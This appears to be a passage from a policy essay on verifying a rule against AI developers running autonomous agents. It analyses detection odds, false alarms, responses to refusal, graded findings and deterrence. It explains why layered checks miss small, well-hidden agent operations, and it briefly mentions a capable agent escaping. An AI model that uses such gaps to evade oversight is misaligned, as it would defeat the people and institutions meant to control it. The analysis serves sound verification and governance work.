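This could easily happen. Suppose half of the violators run thousands of agents and half run only a few. If the checks catch 70, 80 and 100 percent of the large operations but none of the small ones, their average detection rates are still 35, 40 and 50 percent, but all 100 small operations go undetected. An engineer who runs one agent at home on another company's model would escape the chip count, the network taps and the inspector at her desk because her agent doesn't run on the developer's computers, and ten more checks on those computers would miss her too.

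Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification, three based on hardware and three on people. Their claim of independence is more plausible for the large projects they had in mind than for a small group of agents, because large projects leave many kinds of evidence and a small group may leave almost none.

The result also depends on how likely a violation seemed before the checks. If that chance was 50 percent, three clean results lower it to 16 percent if the checks are independent and 33 percent if they overlap completely. If it was 5 percent, they lower it to about 1 percent or 3 percent, respectively. A regulator and a rival state are unlikely to agree on the starting estimate, so the verifier should publish the chance that its checks would have caught a violation and let readers apply it to their own estimates. That chance is about 80 percent if the checks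 are independent and 50 percent if they overlap completely. Only the 80 percent figure would justify writing that a violation "would probably have been found".

### Adding false alarms

The calculation so far assumes that an honest developer never sets off an alarm, but a check might wrongly flag an exempt run, such as a safety test, as a violation. Suppose each of the three checks does this for one in every 1,000 exempt runs it examines, equally often at honest and dishonest developers. The detection rates are the same as before, and the checks are independent.

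| Exempt runs examined by each check | Chance that an honest developer gets three clean results | Chance of a violation after at least one alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 97% | 87% |
| 100 | 74% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 21% |

After three clean results, the chance of a violation is still 5 percent, because false alarms affect honest and dishonest developers alike. But with 1,000 exempt runs, hardly any developer gets three clean results, and an alarm raises the chance of a violation only from 20 to 21 percent, so the verifier usually learns almost nothing.

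A verifier can recover much of the confidence lost to false alarms by comparing each flagged run with the register of exempt uses. If this check clears 95 percent of the false alarms and never clears a real violation, any remaining alarm has a 60 percent chance of being a violation, even with 1,000 exempt runs.

However, inspectors who routinely clear false alarms may start dismissing real violations too. If they dismissed a fifth of the real violations that each check caught, the chance that the developer is in violation despite three clean results would rise from about 5 percent to about 7 percent.

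### Handling ambiguous results

Many alarms will be ambiguous. Suppose the tool-call log is missing for the night of the 3 a.m. bug fix. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence, which verifiers can apply to this case.

The verifier would first ask for an explanation, and the company might answer that the logging server had crashed. A permanent committee of experts from both sides could settle many such questions, as similar bodies have done in arms control. If the answer didn't satisfy the verifier, it would investigate the team more closely, and could check whether other programs lost their logs on the same server and trace every change the team made that month. Baker and colleagues point out that the cost and disruption of such investigations also give developers a reason to keep their records in order.

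The verifier would next get access that it doesn't normally have. An automated check that usually reports only "pass" or "fail" could release more detail. People could then read the underlying records, first the developer's own employees and finally the inspectors.

In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the developer shut down some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation. One missing log would not justify that. Suspending the team's access to models would be less disruptive and would stop any agents the team was running through the company's systems.

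Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, so that a developer can't get away with a serious violation by committing many ambiguous ones. A domestic court probably wouldn't punish a company for a half-proved violation, but the law could make each missing log a breach in itself and raise the fine each time.

Each step in resolving a gap in the evidence needs a deadline. The law might require the developer to preserve all related records immediately, open them to inspectors within 24 hours and explain the gap within three working days. If the gap were still unresolved after two weeks, the verifier would have to lower its finding.

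#### When refusal is a breach

Verifiers can treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence of the underlying violation, which Baker and colleagues note has happened in nuclear non-proliferation. Alternatively, the rules can make refusal a separate, procedural violation. The IAEA's Board did something close to this in June 2025, when it found that Iran's failures to cooperate amounted to non-compliance. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, but it did not find that Iran had diverted any.

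The procedural approach is safer for a tool-only rule, because a company may refuse inspection for reasons other than hiding agents. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign enemies. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found none of the weapons stockpiles his obstruction had seemed to imply. An AI developer might similarly refuse to open a server because it holds the design of an unreleased model.

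Refusal should count as a breach once the verifier has made a specific request within its legal powers, the developer is able to comply, and the deadline has passed. A developer worried about secrets should have to offer another way to answer the same question, such as letting inspectors read the records on its premises. If the two still disagree, a judge could decide within days while the verifier holds a sealed copy of the records. The published finding should report the refusal but not claim that the developer ran agents.

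### Three grades of finding

A verifier could adapt the IAEA's graded wording and add the probability of detection, which the agency leaves out. The numbers below are examples.

| Grade | Wording | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | "The declared activities we examined complied with the rule. We draw no conclusion about undeclared activities." | A signed declaration; a count of the declared chips; account permissions checked on the live system; a random sample of jobs and code changes chosen by the verifier |
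| Substantial | "We found no undeclared agents. If the developer had run 1,000 or more for a month, we would have had at least an 80 percent chance of finding them." | All of the above; invoices from cloud and model suppliers; surprise visits to random teams; private interviews; tests showing that the verifier can find agents on this scale |
| Broad | "We found no sign of any forbidden agent. If even one team had run a few for a week, we would have had at least a 95 percent chance of finding them." | All of the above; complete logs of model use, checked against records the developer doesn't control; a search for use on personal devices and outside services; tests with small, well-hidden agents |

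A verifier should publish that it can draw no conclusion, and explain why, if it has less evidence than the limited finding requires or if an ambiguous result that could change the finding is unresolved. If it finds a forbidden agent, it should report a breach regardless of the other results.

The percentages in the wording have to be measured, which the verifier could do by repeatedly planting hidden test agents. If the true detection rate were 80 percent, the inspectors would find 14 out of 14 test agents only about 4 percent of the time, so a perfect score on 14 tests is good evidence that the rate is higher than 80 percent. To support a claim of 95 percent, they would need to find 59 out of 59, and any misses would mean more tests. The test agents also have to be concealed the way a determined developer would conceal them, because finding 59 agents that nobody had tried to disguise wouldn't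 justify the broad finding.

### A domestic regulator and a rival state

A domestic regulator with the right legal powers could plausibly reach the substantial finding. It could question employees under oath, make unannounced visits, protect whistleblowers, and order cloud companies and banks to hand over records. The developer would have to hide its agents from its own country's courts and police. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready, and a domestic regulator can get such access more easily than anyone else.

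A rival state would have to assume that the developer's government was helping it cheat. That government could supply secret chips, issue false invoices and coach witnesses. It would also limit what foreign inspectors saw, for fear of espionage. The rival's intelligence agencies may discover a data center or recruit an insider, but Harack and colleagues conclude that one state can't reliably check another's compliance with AI rules without the other's cooperation. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today but probably could after about five years of serious work. Until then, a rival state could at best reach the limited finding, and only at sites where the other government let it in.

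The rival state would have little reason to trust the domestic regulator's finding, since the regulator's government would want its own companies to win. The IAEA works with national authorities that keep accounts of nuclear material, but it also sends its own inspectors. A treaty on agents could work the same way, with the domestic regulator doing most of the verification and foreign inspectors repeating a randomly chosen part of it.

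### Is partial assurance enough?

George Shultz, the US secretary of state, told senators in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". He was defending a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles, and argued that its overlapping checks were good enough.

Partial assurance may be worth accepting because a developer deciding whether to cheat has to consider the chance of being caught. If hidden agents were worth $100 million a year to it and it had a 50 percent chance of being caught, a fine of more than $200 million would make cheating unprofitable on average. The developer wouldn't know the exact odds either, since an employee who seemed loyal could report it. Partial assurance may also reassure competitors. A company that believes its rivals would be caught running 30,000 agents has less reason to run its own, even if it suspects that one of them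 is running five.

Deterrence is much weaker against small operations. If the chance of being caught were 5 percent, deterring a violation worth the same $100 million would take a fine of more than $2 billion. Repeating the checks each year may not help. If each year's checks had an independent 50 percent chance of detecting a violation, only 3 percent of violators would go undetected for five years, but a developer that had found a blind spot could use it indefinitely.

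Harack and colleagues consider a perfect system that covers 80 percent of a state's computing hardware. They say that how much the other 20 percent should worry the verifier depends on the purpose of the agreement. At a developer with 500,000 chips, the same gap would leave 100,000 chips uncovered, enough to run more than a million agents under the assumptions used earlier for compute accounting. Even 99.99 percent coverage would leave 50 chips uncovered, enough to run several hundred agents.

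States have accepted very different levels of assurance for different weapons. They spent decades negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved how to verify it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought that secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously.

If a tool-only rule is meant to keep developers from handing most of their research over to AI, a few hidden agents would do little harm, and the substantial finding would be enough. If lawmakers instead fear that a single capable agent could escape or discover a dangerous new method, one small team running one could defeat the rule while the developer held a truthful certificate that large-scale use was unlikely. Lawmakers would then need the broad finding, or a rule that kept such capable models out of the company.
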